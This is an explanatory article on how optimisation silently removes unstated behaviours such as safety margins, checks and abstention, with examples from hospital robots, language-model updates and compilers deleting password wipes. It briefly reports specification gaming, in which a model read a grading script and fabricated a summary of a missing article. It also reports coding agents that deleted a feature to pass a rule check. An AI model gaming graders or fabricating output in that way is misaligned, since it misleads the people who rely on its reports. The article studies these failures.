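# How to detect valued but unstated behaviours that optimisation has removed

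## What it means for an optimiser to remove a behaviour nobody specified

Engineers improve most systems by changing them and keeping the changes that raise some score. The score covers only part of what people want. The rest depends on behaviours the system happens to have, such as keeping its distance from danger or declining to guess. Optimisation can remove these behaviours while every metric holds steady or rises. Software engineers, accident investigators and machine-learning researchers have all met this problem, mostly under different names.

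In an invented example, a hospital owns a robot that carries medicines between wards. The engineer who wrote its first controller made it stop for one second at every blind corner and confirm each destination both from its map and by reading the sign on the door. Neither behaviour appears in any requirements document. A year later the hospital wants faster deliveries, so a team runs a tuning program that tries thousands of variants of the controller in simulation and keeps whichever completes the most deliveries per hour without a collision. The simulated corridors contain no people and the simulated map is never wrong, so the winning variant neither stops at corners nor reads signs. Deliveries go up by 8%, collisions in simulation stay at zero, and the team installs the new version. But the nurses are used to the robot stopping, and some of them walk round corners without looking, so it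 could now hit them.

The tuning program is an *optimiser*, meaning any process that changes a system to raise a score. Other examples are evolution, the gradient training of a neural network, a compiler, an automatic repair tool, and a team that adjusts a product until a usage figure improves. The score is called the *objective*. Here it is deliveries per hour without collisions, but it can also be a reward, a fitness function or a set of tests to pass. Stopping at corners and reading signs are *implicit behaviours*, which people rely on but neither the objective nor the tests cover. The pause at corners is also a *caution margin*, the slack between normal operation and failure, which may consist of distance, time or readiness to decline. Reading the sign is a *redundant check*, a second safeguard that changes nothing while the first one works. The hospital lost both behaviours through *silent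 removal*, which means that an implicit behaviour disappeared and no score that anyone was watching fell.

Industrial accidents are a well-studied counterpart. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described workplaces where staff look for ways of working that take less effort, managers press for ways that cost less, and both pressures move practice towards the edge of what is safe. Plants with several overlapping defences are especially exposed to this drift, because the violation of one defence "has no immediate, visible effect" while the others hold. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, on Rasmussen's reading, people in separate parts of a shipping company had each economised in their own area, and none of them could see the state of all the defences at once. The evidence comes largely from accident reports and field studies, so it shows how safety margins erode before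 a disaster better than it shows how often they erode without one.

### How people come to rely on what nobody promised

Users learn a system mostly by using it, so they learn many behaviours that its makers never promised. Google's book on its own engineering practice states this as Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an API (the set of calls through which other programs use a piece of software) has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its contract promises. The book's example is the hash table, a data structure that returns its contents in a seemingly arbitrary order. Programmers know they shouldn't rely on that order, but some of their code still does, often because one library passes its output to another. Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this. Some code uses the shuffling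 as a random-number generator, so removing it would break that code.

*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) calls such properties *de facto specs*. Speed is a common example. Specifications rarely mention running time, but a change in widely used code can suddenly make an application much slower.

Warning users that a behaviour may change does little to stop them relying on it. Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, recounts how Google introduced a fast hash function with a comment saying that the algorithm might change from time to time. Code that needed it to stay the same accumulated anyway, from tests that expected a stable order to production systems that used the hash values as cache keys. Kennelly writes as an optimiser and treats observable but unspecified behaviour as a large source of speed gains. This causes trouble because optimisers are free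 to change behaviours that nobody promised, and users rely on those behaviours too. Kennelly recommends randomising whatever should stay free to change, so that nobody can come to depend on it, and writing a test for whatever should stay the same.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. A developer who tries out such a prompt sees the behaviour and has no reason to write it down, but a model update can then weaken it. Across updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the share among stated ones. One update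 of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates have probably changed since.

Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o followed requirements only 85.0% of the time when the prompt contained 19 of them. Nobody can list every requirement either. As *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (2023) points out, requirements that seemed too obvious to document at the start of a project become obscure as people change roles. Reviewers cannot always recover missing requirements from the code, because when they find an unchecked condition, they often cannot tell whether the developer left the check out on purpose.

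### Three ways a behaviour goes

An optimiser may remove a behaviour because it cost score, lose it because nothing maintained it, or displace it with some other change.

Pausing at corners lowered the robot's score because it took time away from deliveries, so variants with shorter pauses won. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gives a real example, in which coding agents (language models that edit software) repaired code that broke a design rule. Some Python repairs satisfied a rule about how a program's layers may depend on each other by deleting a feature that should have been moved. The feature counted as a violation while it was in the wrong layer, so deleting it brought the count to zero. Working alone, the largest of the three models deleted the feature most often.

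A behaviour can also be lost through drift, when the optimiser is under no pressure to remove it or keep it. If reading the door sign had taken no time, for example, some random change would sooner or later have broken that behaviour. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found something close to this in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes several answers to each problem and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. When every answer is right, none scores above the average, so a problem the model has mastered stops contributing any training signal, and the model can drift until it no longer solves it.

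To isolate the effect, they collected the successful answers from such runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. For one small Llama model on coding problems, the copy trained in the original order gained 41.8 percentage points, counting each problem at its best point in training, but had lost 12.4 of those by the end. Its average score still rose by 29 points, so the average alone would not have revealed the loss. The shuffled copy gained 37.5 points and lost 4.3. Mixing old successes back into training reduced the loss in all six settings they tried. Here the reward covered the skill, so a problem the model began to fail could start producing a training signal again. An implicit behaviour cannot recover this way, because the objective never contains a term for it.

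In displacement, nobody considers the lost behaviour. The robot's team might have replaced its cornering routine with a smoother one that was better by every measure they used, and the pause would have disappeared because it was part of the old routine. The distinction between displacement and drift is less clear in neural networks, because all behaviours share the same weights and an update meant for one problem changes the answers to others.

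Biologists have argued over the same three explanations for the blindness of cavefish. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, lists them as direct selection against eyes, random genetic drift, and selection for some other trait whose genes also shrink the eyes. Crosses between cavefish and their sighted surface relatives can help distinguish some of these. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* describes a cross of more than 500 hybrids in which the cave variant reduced eye size at every region of the genome tied to eyes, but increased pigment at some of the regions tied to pigment and reduced it at others. Drift should produce a mixture of increases and reductions, so the eyes probably shrank through selection. Borowsky took the consistent reduction as a sign of selection against eyes themselves. The published reply,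 *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression*, accepts that selection acted but maintains that eyes could still have shrunk as a by-product of selection on something else.

An engineer can use the same test, with the advantage of being able to repeat the tuning from several random starting points. If the pause shrinks every time, some pressure in the tuning is shortening it. If it shrinks in some runs and lengthens in others, it is probably drifting. To learn whether the pause itself was lowering the score, the engineer can put it back into the tuned controller and see whether the score drops.

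The right repair depends on why the behaviour disappeared. If it lowered the score, the next round of tuning will remove it again, however carefully an engineer restores it by hand, unless someone changes the objective or adds a constraint. If it drifted away, it is easy to restore and needs only light upkeep, such as replaying successes, as Shen and colleagues did. If a new behaviour displaced it, someone has to find the change responsible and work out whether the two can coexist.

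The cause of the loss also affects where to look. Removing a behaviour that held the score down tends to make the score jump, so the changes that brought the largest gains are worth inspecting first. Drift causes no such jump and can be slow. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* notes that mutation pressure alone would take a long time to make a whole population blind. A loss through drift may therefore be visible between versions a year apart but not between neighbouring ones.

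### Loopholes and measured losses

Silent removal is easy to confuse with specification gaming, which exploits a loophole in the objective. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Silent removal is instead the loss of something they wanted, and it need not raise the score.

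Often, though, the same event can be described as an added behaviour or a missing one. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which came as an empty file, and the prompt explained that the grader would check only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script and then made up a summary of an article that was not there. This is both an added fabrication and a missing report of a problem, but it counts as a loss only if an earlier version did report the problem. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found gaming between 32% and 170% more frequent afterwards. This increase may not reflect the loss of an honest habit, because they also observe that the earlier models had more trouble making progress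 in this test, sometimes too much to game it at all, and a model that never reached the empty file gave no evidence that it would have reported it.

An evaluator who describes the change as a lost behaviour will count how often the warning appears, which detects both models that invent answers and models that skip the task without saying so. An evaluator who describes it as an added behaviour will search the outputs for invented answers and miss the models that skip the task.

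Whether a removal goes unnoticed depends on what people are measuring. If they already measure the capability, its score drops and someone investigates. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained further on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A team running only the first two tests would have missed this loss, which a multilingual test would have shown as an ordinary regression.

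Thede and colleagues also separate what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it does by default. Many implicit behaviours are defaults, including *abstention*, which means declining to answer when a question has no answer or the model does not know it. A model may stop abstaining by default even though it still can when prompted well. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that they tabulate, nine measured factual knowledge and two measured willingness to answer. Thede and colleagues add that some drift is a trade-off rather than damage, since shorter answers suit some users but not others.

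### What an investigator has to work with

The most useful tool is a *reference version*, an earlier or hand-built system that still has the behaviour and can be used for comparison. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) provides an example. A coding agent and a human developer each made the same fix to a small software project, and both fixes passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on a name that the developer's version had defined for the whole module. When that code was added to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to the original task. The agent's version had seemed complete until it was compared with the developer's.

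*Checkpoints*, saved copies of a model at points in its training, help to show when a behaviour was lost. The objective shows which behaviours would have lowered the score, the tests show which losses would have been detected, and usage logs give some idea of what people had come to expect. Outsiders often have none of this and must work from the released product alone.

Four methods use these materials. *Ablation* means removing or disabling one part of a system, its training signal or its instructions to find out what depended on that part. For instance, giving the robot a wrong map would show whether it can still reach the right door without relying on the map.

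A *behavioural diff* systematically compares what two versions of a system do on the same inputs, and can reveal changes nobody thought to look for. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) compared a model's behaviour on 731 software tasks before and after training. The share of runs containing a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, so optimisation can add checks as well as remove them.

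*Coverage* is the share of a system's code, states or behaviours that a test suite exercises. A *deletion test* removes a behaviour on purpose to see whether any test fails. If the hospital's team had deleted the pause before tuning and seen every test pass, they would have known that no test protected it.

Monitoring use after release can show whether people were relying on something nobody had thought to list, which the other methods can miss. At the hospital, the evidence would be a series of near-misses at corners, available only after the nurses had started meeting the robot there.

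## Theory: why unrewarded behaviour disappears and why its absence is hard to see

The hospital robot stopped pausing at corners because pausing took time away from deliveries. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made the general point that a system optimising many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

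Russell offered this as a remark, without proof, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that it isn't obviously true. The claim probably holds when the optimiser pushes the named variables to values that would not arise naturally, but it may not when those variables only have to reach some ordinary value. For example, a robot told to make forty deliveries a day may have time left for its pauses, but one told to deliver as much as possible can use that time for more deliveries.

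### Attributes that compete for one resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value, and people's utility U rises with each of them. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources run out, nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the optimiser eventually approaches the highest score the constraint allows.

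Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on a named one, so the process would not yet have reached its best state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four valued attributes. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with a minimum of zero for each attribute and a starting point that keeps the arithmetic simple.

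| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective rises throughout, while utility first climbs to 20, the highest value the constraint allows, and then falls below its starting value. A team that checked its objective against user surveys halfway through would have found the two in agreement.

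A second theorem concerns how large the loss can get. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the constraint form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided some attribute left out of the objective has a low enough minimum. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, described the result more modestly, saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

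In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. First, it shows that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low, and they might not be. If the feed in the table had started at 2 for every attribute, with most of its resources unused, it would have improved from 8 to 14.14 despite losing all its diversity and well-being. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although an incomplete objective can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

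Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some unnamed attribute is currently above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. By the first theorem, optimising to the end must then leave people worse off than they were. An engineer can apply this to the reference version by asking whether any number of extra deliveries could make up for losing the pause altogether. If not, tuning the robot to the limit will do net harm.

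These results describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small gains in score are real gains if the objective names the attributes that matter most at the moment and the optimiser wastes nothing. They suggest revising the objective as conditions change, or holding the unnamed attributes constant. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure or control attributes that they often left out because they could not measure them. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall. With silent removal, however, the team may have no sign that things are getting worse.

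Adding the missing attributes to the objective helps only if their weights are right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross gives the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both are still highest when satisfaction is zero, because cheaper ingredients always allow enough extra meals to compensate. The robot's team could make the same mistake by awarding 0.1 points for each pause when the time it takes is worth 0.2. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but leave open how often training would produce one.

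People also have to think of an attribute before they can name it. Reward rubrics score a language model's answers on a list of desirable properties, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out that whoever writes the list must know in advance which properties to reward.

### Why stated limits get used up

An engineer might protect a margin by writing it as a limit. Suppose the robot's first controller usually passed people at 120 cm, and the team adds a rule that it must never come closer than 50 cm. Passing closer shortens the route, so the tuned robot passes at 50 cm. As in the first theorem, a controller that passed at 60 cm could not be the best, because moving 10 cm closer would save time without breaking the rule.

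When a limit changes the outcome of optimisation, the outcome tends to lie right on the limit. An optimum stays away from a limit only when something else in the score keeps it away, and it would then still beat nearby solutions if the limit were removed. The team probably chose 50 cm as the closest acceptable approach in an awkward situation, but it has become the normal distance.

This leaves no room for error. If the robot's position is as likely to be slightly too close as slightly too far, about half of its passes will break the rule. Training can restore some margin, but only if the simulation includes these errors and penalises each breach. The optimal path then moves back from the limit until another centimetre would lose as much reward through delay as it saved in expected penalties. In the cliff-walking task, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the shortest route runs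 along the edge, and whether a learner keeps back from it depends on how it accounts for its own random missteps.

### Hazards too rare to learn from

A caution margin can disappear even when the objective penalises the harm it prevents. Suppose a margin lowers the score by 1 point per episode (one run of the task) and prevents an accident in 1 episode in 10,000. If an accident lowers the score by 50,000 points, the margin saves an average of 5 points per episode, which is more than the 1 point it takes away. An optimiser with perfect information would therefore keep it.

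Training gives the optimiser only a sample. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing the hazard, the probability that n episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 2,000 training episodes this is

0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

In about four training runs out of five, the hazard never appears and the variant without the margin finishes 2,000 points ahead, which gives the learner a reason to drop the margin. In the remaining runs, the hazard appears at least once in 2,000 episodes, which makes it look at least five times as common as it is and exaggerates the reason to keep the margin. Even across ten independent runs, or 20,000 episodes, there is a 14% chance that the hazard never appears.

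Testers face the same arithmetic. To have a 95% chance of meeting the hazard at least once, they need enough episodes that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 episodes, or fifteen times the length of the training run. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of episodes needed for any rare event is about 3/p, where p is the event's probability per episode. Similarly, a tester who sees no accident in 2,000 episodes can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 2,000, which is fifteen times the true rate.

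Both figures assume that hazards arrive independently and at a constant rate. If the dangerous situation arises only during building work, a tester could run 30,000 episodes in a month without building work and never meet it. But a tester who already knows the hazard can stage it and learn something from a single episode, so the large number applies to hazards that nobody has thought to stage.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

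The model of competing attributes assumes that each attribute uses some resource, so it leaves out behaviours that use none, such as, perhaps, reading a door sign. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

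One of their simplest examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate of transmission, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.3 with 10 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. The forecast a fitting program produces depends on where it starts searching.

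D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance details of training. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. On versions with altered brightness it was only 0.3 points, so training had constrained some untested behaviours much more tightly than others. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images, so picking the top scorer would not have found the most robust copy.

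Models that detect eye disease showed similar differences. Two copies had almost identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four types of camera used in training, but differed clearly on a fifth.

As with repeated tunings of the hospital robot, if a behaviour survives in some copies and not in others, the score probably doesn't depend on it. Such a behaviour can be easy to protect, because some of the equally high-scoring models already have it, and a team that tests for it can choose one of those without giving up any score. The problem also appears in models more recent than those of 2020. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that language models with the same training data and safety training still differ in which harmful requests they refuse.

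### Checking a removal after the fact

Even with both versions and a list of everything the optimiser deleted, it can be very hard to tell whether a deletion did any harm. Deng and Namjoshi proved this in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (2016) for the removal of *dead stores*, an ordinary compiler optimisation. A dead store is an instruction that writes a value to memory that the program never reads. Compilers delete dead stores to save time, but sometimes the deleted instruction was there to erase a password.

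Deng and Namjoshi compared two questions about such a deletion. The first is whether the deletion was correct, meaning the program still produces the same outputs. A checker can answer this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with program size. It confirms that the two versions differ only in the listed stores, then repeats the analysis that found those stores dead.

The second question is whether the deletion opened a new information leak. A program leaks if two runs that differ only in a secret input produce different outputs, or finish with different values in memory not meant to hold secrets. For programs with a finite number of states, deciding this is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. For programs in general the problem is undecidable,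 so no procedure can always give the right answer.

The proof takes any program R that has no inputs or outputs and adds two instructions after it. The first copies a secret into an ordinary variable, and the second overwrites that variable with "false". Nothing reads the variable afterwards, so the overwrite is a dead store and the compiler may delete it. If the compiler does so and R finishes, the program ends with the secret in memory. If R runs for ever, the program never copies the secret, so there is no leak. A procedure that could always detect the leak could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

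These theorems don't carry over directly to learned systems. They concern the worst case, so most real deletions could still be easy to check. A tester may also find a particular leak by trying inputs. The undecidability result does not apply to a neural network that processes an input once and stops, because that is a finite computation without open-ended loops. The closest of these results is for finite-state programs without loops, where the security question is co-NP-complete. A tester who finds a leak in such a program can demonstrate it quickly by showing the inputs that cause it, but no efficient method is known for proving in every case that there are no leaks. An agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to the general case.

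Learned systems are in one respect harder to check than compiled programs. Deng and Namjoshi's checker starts with a list of the deleted instructions and an exact definition of a leak. Gradient training adjusts millions or billions of weights together and produces no list of deleted behaviours, and few teams have an exact definition of the behaviours they would want to keep.

Deng and Namjoshi build the protection into the optimiser. Their algorithm tracks which variables might hold secrets and deletes a dead store only when it can show that the deletion is safe. It runs in polynomial time, but in exchange it sometimes keeps a store that it could safely have deleted. The equivalent for the robot would be a tuning program that keeps the pause unless someone has shown that nobody depends on it.

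### Are unplanned changes losses by default?

Because checking is so hard, a default assumption about unplanned changes would help. One common argument is that an unplanned change to a well-tuned system will probably make it worse, just as any step from the top of a hill leads down.

The argument is stronger for systems with many adjustable settings. Suppose a system's value falls with the square of its distance from the best combination of settings. It currently sits at distance r from that point, and an unplanned change moves it by 0.2r in a random direction. If θ is the angle between the change and the direction of the best point, the new squared distance is

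r² + 0.04r² − 0.4r² cos θ,

so the change helps only if cos θ is greater than 0.1. With three settings, this happens 45% of the time. With 1,000 settings, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of improvement, and fewer than 1 change in 1,000 helps. The size of the step matters too. As the steps get smaller, the share that help approaches one half, however many settings there are.

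The argument also depends on something having tuned the system for the quality in question. The objective cannot have done this for an implicit behaviour, but other processes may have. The engineer who wrote the robot's first controller may have watched people in corridors, and a mature product often contains years of fixes that followed complaints. Users also adapt, and the nurses' habits at corners made the pause more valuable than it was on the first day. Neth makes a related appeal to Chesterton's fence, the principle that a reformer should find out why someone built a fence before taking it down.

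Language models provide some evidence, because developers often fine-tune them (train a finished model further on narrower data) and can then measure qualities the new training did not target. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that any amount of fine-tuning, on harmful or benign data, increased hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes many models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. In many risk categories, the average model became riskier, as the presumption predicts. But in many categories the standard deviation was larger than the average shift. If the shifts followed a bell curve, more than 16% of the models became safer in those categories.

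More severe side effects seem to be less consistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open models did this consistently across random seeds, and stopping training early often avoided the problem while keeping most of the task progress. Likewise, only a small minority of unstated requirements dropped sharply in the model updates that Yang and colleagues studied.

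The presumption therefore justifies inspecting an unplanned change, but not reversing it without looking. It is weakest where nobody ever tuned the system for the quality in question, or where conditions have changed since the tuning. Deng and Namjoshi give an example in which a deletion made a program safer. The program copied a credit card number into a variable, used it, set the variable to zero, and then stored the last four digits of the number there. The last two writes were both dead stores. Deleting the second one left the zero in place, so the variable no longer held any part of the card number.

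## Compilers and automatic repair tools that deleted safety checks

Software gives the clearest evidence of silent removal because the original program survives. A compiler leaves the source code unchanged when it generates machine code, and a repair tool produces a patch listing the lines it added and deleted. An investigator can identify what was removed, restore it and run both versions on the same input.

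### How a compiler deletes a password wipe

D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a short function in the language C that

1. sets aside 64 bytes of memory,
2. reads the user's password into them,
3. computes a hash of the password (a fingerprint from which the password is hard to recover),
4. overwrites the 64 bytes with zeros, and
5. returns the hash.

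The fourth step is there because a function's memory keeps its contents after the function returns, until other code reuses the space. In the meantime, an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere that exposes the program's memory could read the password.

An optimising compiler looks for dead stores, so it checks whether anything reads the 64 bytes after the fourth step. The only remaining step returns the hash, which is stored elsewhere in memory, and after that no valid C program can read the function's local variables. The zeros therefore cannot affect any output, so the compiler deletes the instruction that writes them. GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, does this by default when optimisation is on. The new program returns the same hash a little sooner and passes any test that checks the hash, but the password is still in memory.

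Wiping secrets from memory is a backup safeguard, and OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, once needed it. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) describes an OpenSSH flaw, patched in 2016, that let a malicious server read users' private keys through a combination of exposed memory and faulty wipes. The developers of the GCC compiler had received a bug report titled "Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security" in 2002.

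### Correct optimisations that break security

Researchers have formally proved that dead store elimination preserves what a program computes, so it is not a compiler bug. D'Silva and colleagues use the term *correctness-security gap* for cases where an optimisation preserves a program's function but breaks a security guarantee in the source code. They trace the gap to the proofs, which describe the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it. The proofs therefore don't cover bytes left over in memory or the time a calculation takes.

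Other standard optimisations can also remove security properties that the code relies on but doesn't state. Inlining copies a function's body into the code that calls it, which can keep a password buffer in use for as long as the caller runs. Code motion reorders instructions, so a program written to check its privileges before loading a secret may instead load the secret first and erase it if the check fails.

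Compilers also delete checks because they may assume that a program never performs an operation the C standard leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, gives an example from GCC's bug tracker in which a function reads through a pointer and then checks whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler assumes the pointer isn't null and deletes the check. On some embedded devices such a read doesn't crash, and the programmer had relied on the check.

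Xu and colleagues reviewed 4,827 candidate reports, 1,601 from compiler bug trackers and 3,226 from the history of the Linux kernel. In about 1,500 hours, they confirmed 122 security bugs of 48 types that a correct compiler had introduced. In 60 of them, the compiler had removed security-related code because of assumptions it made. Another 21, including the password wipe, left sensitive data in memory for too long or let it reach somewhere it did not belong. About half of the 122 could crash the program, a fifth could leak information, a fifth could make the system hang, and 9.8% let something past a security check.

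These figures show how varied the problem is but are weak evidence of how common it is, because the set includes only bugs that someone noticed and described in words a keyword search could find. The set probably under-represents deleted wipes because they produce no symptom.

### Whose fault is it?

Compiler developers answer that they keep the promises they made. In one exchange, a GCC developer pointed out that the compiler is meant to preserve only the meaning that the ISO standard gives to C programs. Developers usually mark such reports "INVALID". Their position has merit, since the standard is public and users want speed. D'Silva and colleagues want compilers to change, but they also decline to call them buggy for failing a criterion they weren't designed to meet. They put the slowdown from disabling all optimisation at around fivefold in one case.

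Programmers reply that nobody can follow the rules in practice. The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of about seven years' experience in C. Ninety per cent knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never occurs, and 42% knew that this assumption can create security bugs. On a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's responsibility) to 9 (entirely the compiler's), their average answer was just under 6.

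Even programmers who know the rules struggle, because compilers keep improving. The Linux kernel's developers replaced one deleted wipe with a function meant to resist optimisation, but later had to patch that function twice, once after a new optimisation in GCC and once for a different compiler, Clang.

Yang and colleagues tested how well specialists prevent compilers from deleting a wipe. They first surveyed the techniques that security projects use. Some call a function that the operating system guarantees, which works but isn't available everywhere. Others put the wipe in a separate file so that the compiler cannot analyse what it does, but this fails when the compiler optimises all the files together. Others mark the memory with *volatile*, a C keyword for data that may change outside the program's control. This worked on every compiler the researchers tested, though the C standard does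 not strictly guarantee it.

They then modified Clang to report every wipe it deleted and compiled 11 well-known security projects with it. The compiler removed 51 wipes across seven of the projects, and 32 of those covered sensitive data. Only three projects had a sound wiping function and used it everywhere. Four had a function that could fail in some configuration, and the other four had a sound one but did not always call it. The compiler removed 11 wipes from Tarsnap, a backup program, ten of them on sensitive data. None of these removals was exploitable on its own, since an attacker would also need a way to read the memory.

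Professional security programmers got this wrong in eight of eleven projects, so leaving it to programmers will not work. The compiler can solve the problem instead. Yang and colleagues built a version of Clang that keeps any write that might be a wipe, and it barely slowed programs down. This fix does not address the other kinds of bug. Xu and colleagues found that turning off all of GCC's optimisations more than tripled running time and prevented only 68% of the bugs they tested.

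### Comparing a program before and after optimisation

Yang and colleagues could list deleted wipes because they changed the compiler to report them. The prototype in *Compiler Optimizations with Retrofitting Transformations* (Lim, Ganapathy and Nagarakatte, 2017) instead compares the program before and after optimisation. It is meant for use with tools that insert safety checks automatically, for example before every memory access. The optimiser then removes many of these checks. Most of those removals are correct, because a second check of the same access is redundant, so the prototype has to find the ones that matter.

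The prototype starts from the event that a check protects, such as a memory access or an addition. Each event has a label that survives optimisation, so the prototype can find the same event in the original and optimised versions. For each version, it lists every path through the function that reaches the event and writes each path as a logical formula made up of the branches taken and the instructions executed. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, to check whether any input reaches the event in one version but not the other. Removing a check lets extra inputs reach the event if the check was necessary, but not if it was pointless.

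A C function that adds two numbers might include a check that halts the program if both are positive but their sum is smaller than the first. This can happen only when the sum is too large to store and wraps round. C leaves that behaviour undefined, so the compiler removes the check. The solver can then find two large numbers that halt the original program but not the optimised version.

The prototype caught every wrongly deleted check in an overflow checker that the researchers had written to be vulnerable to such deletions. While building the prototype, they also found a real bug in SoftBoundCETS, their own memory-safety tool. SoftBoundCETS looks up each pointer's limits by its position in a function's argument list. When the optimiser removed an unused argument, the positions shifted and the remaining checks used the wrong limits. The researchers then confirmed that the prototype could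 detect this bug in a small test program.

The prototype examined 1,193 events in nine benchmark programs fitted with two existing checking tools. It confirmed that the check had survived for 1,130 of them, could not confirm it for 41, and ran out of time on 22. The researchers had not yet determined how many of the 41 were false alarms. They also limited the analysis to at most ten paths and roughly 200 instructions per event, and did not trace paths from one function into another. Loops and memory required approximations that can hide real errors, which fits Deng and Namjoshi's proof that no general procedure can find every leak.

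Someone also has to name the protected events beforehand. As built, the prototype would miss the deleted password wipe because the wipe doesn't guard any later event.

### Repair tools that pass tests by deleting code

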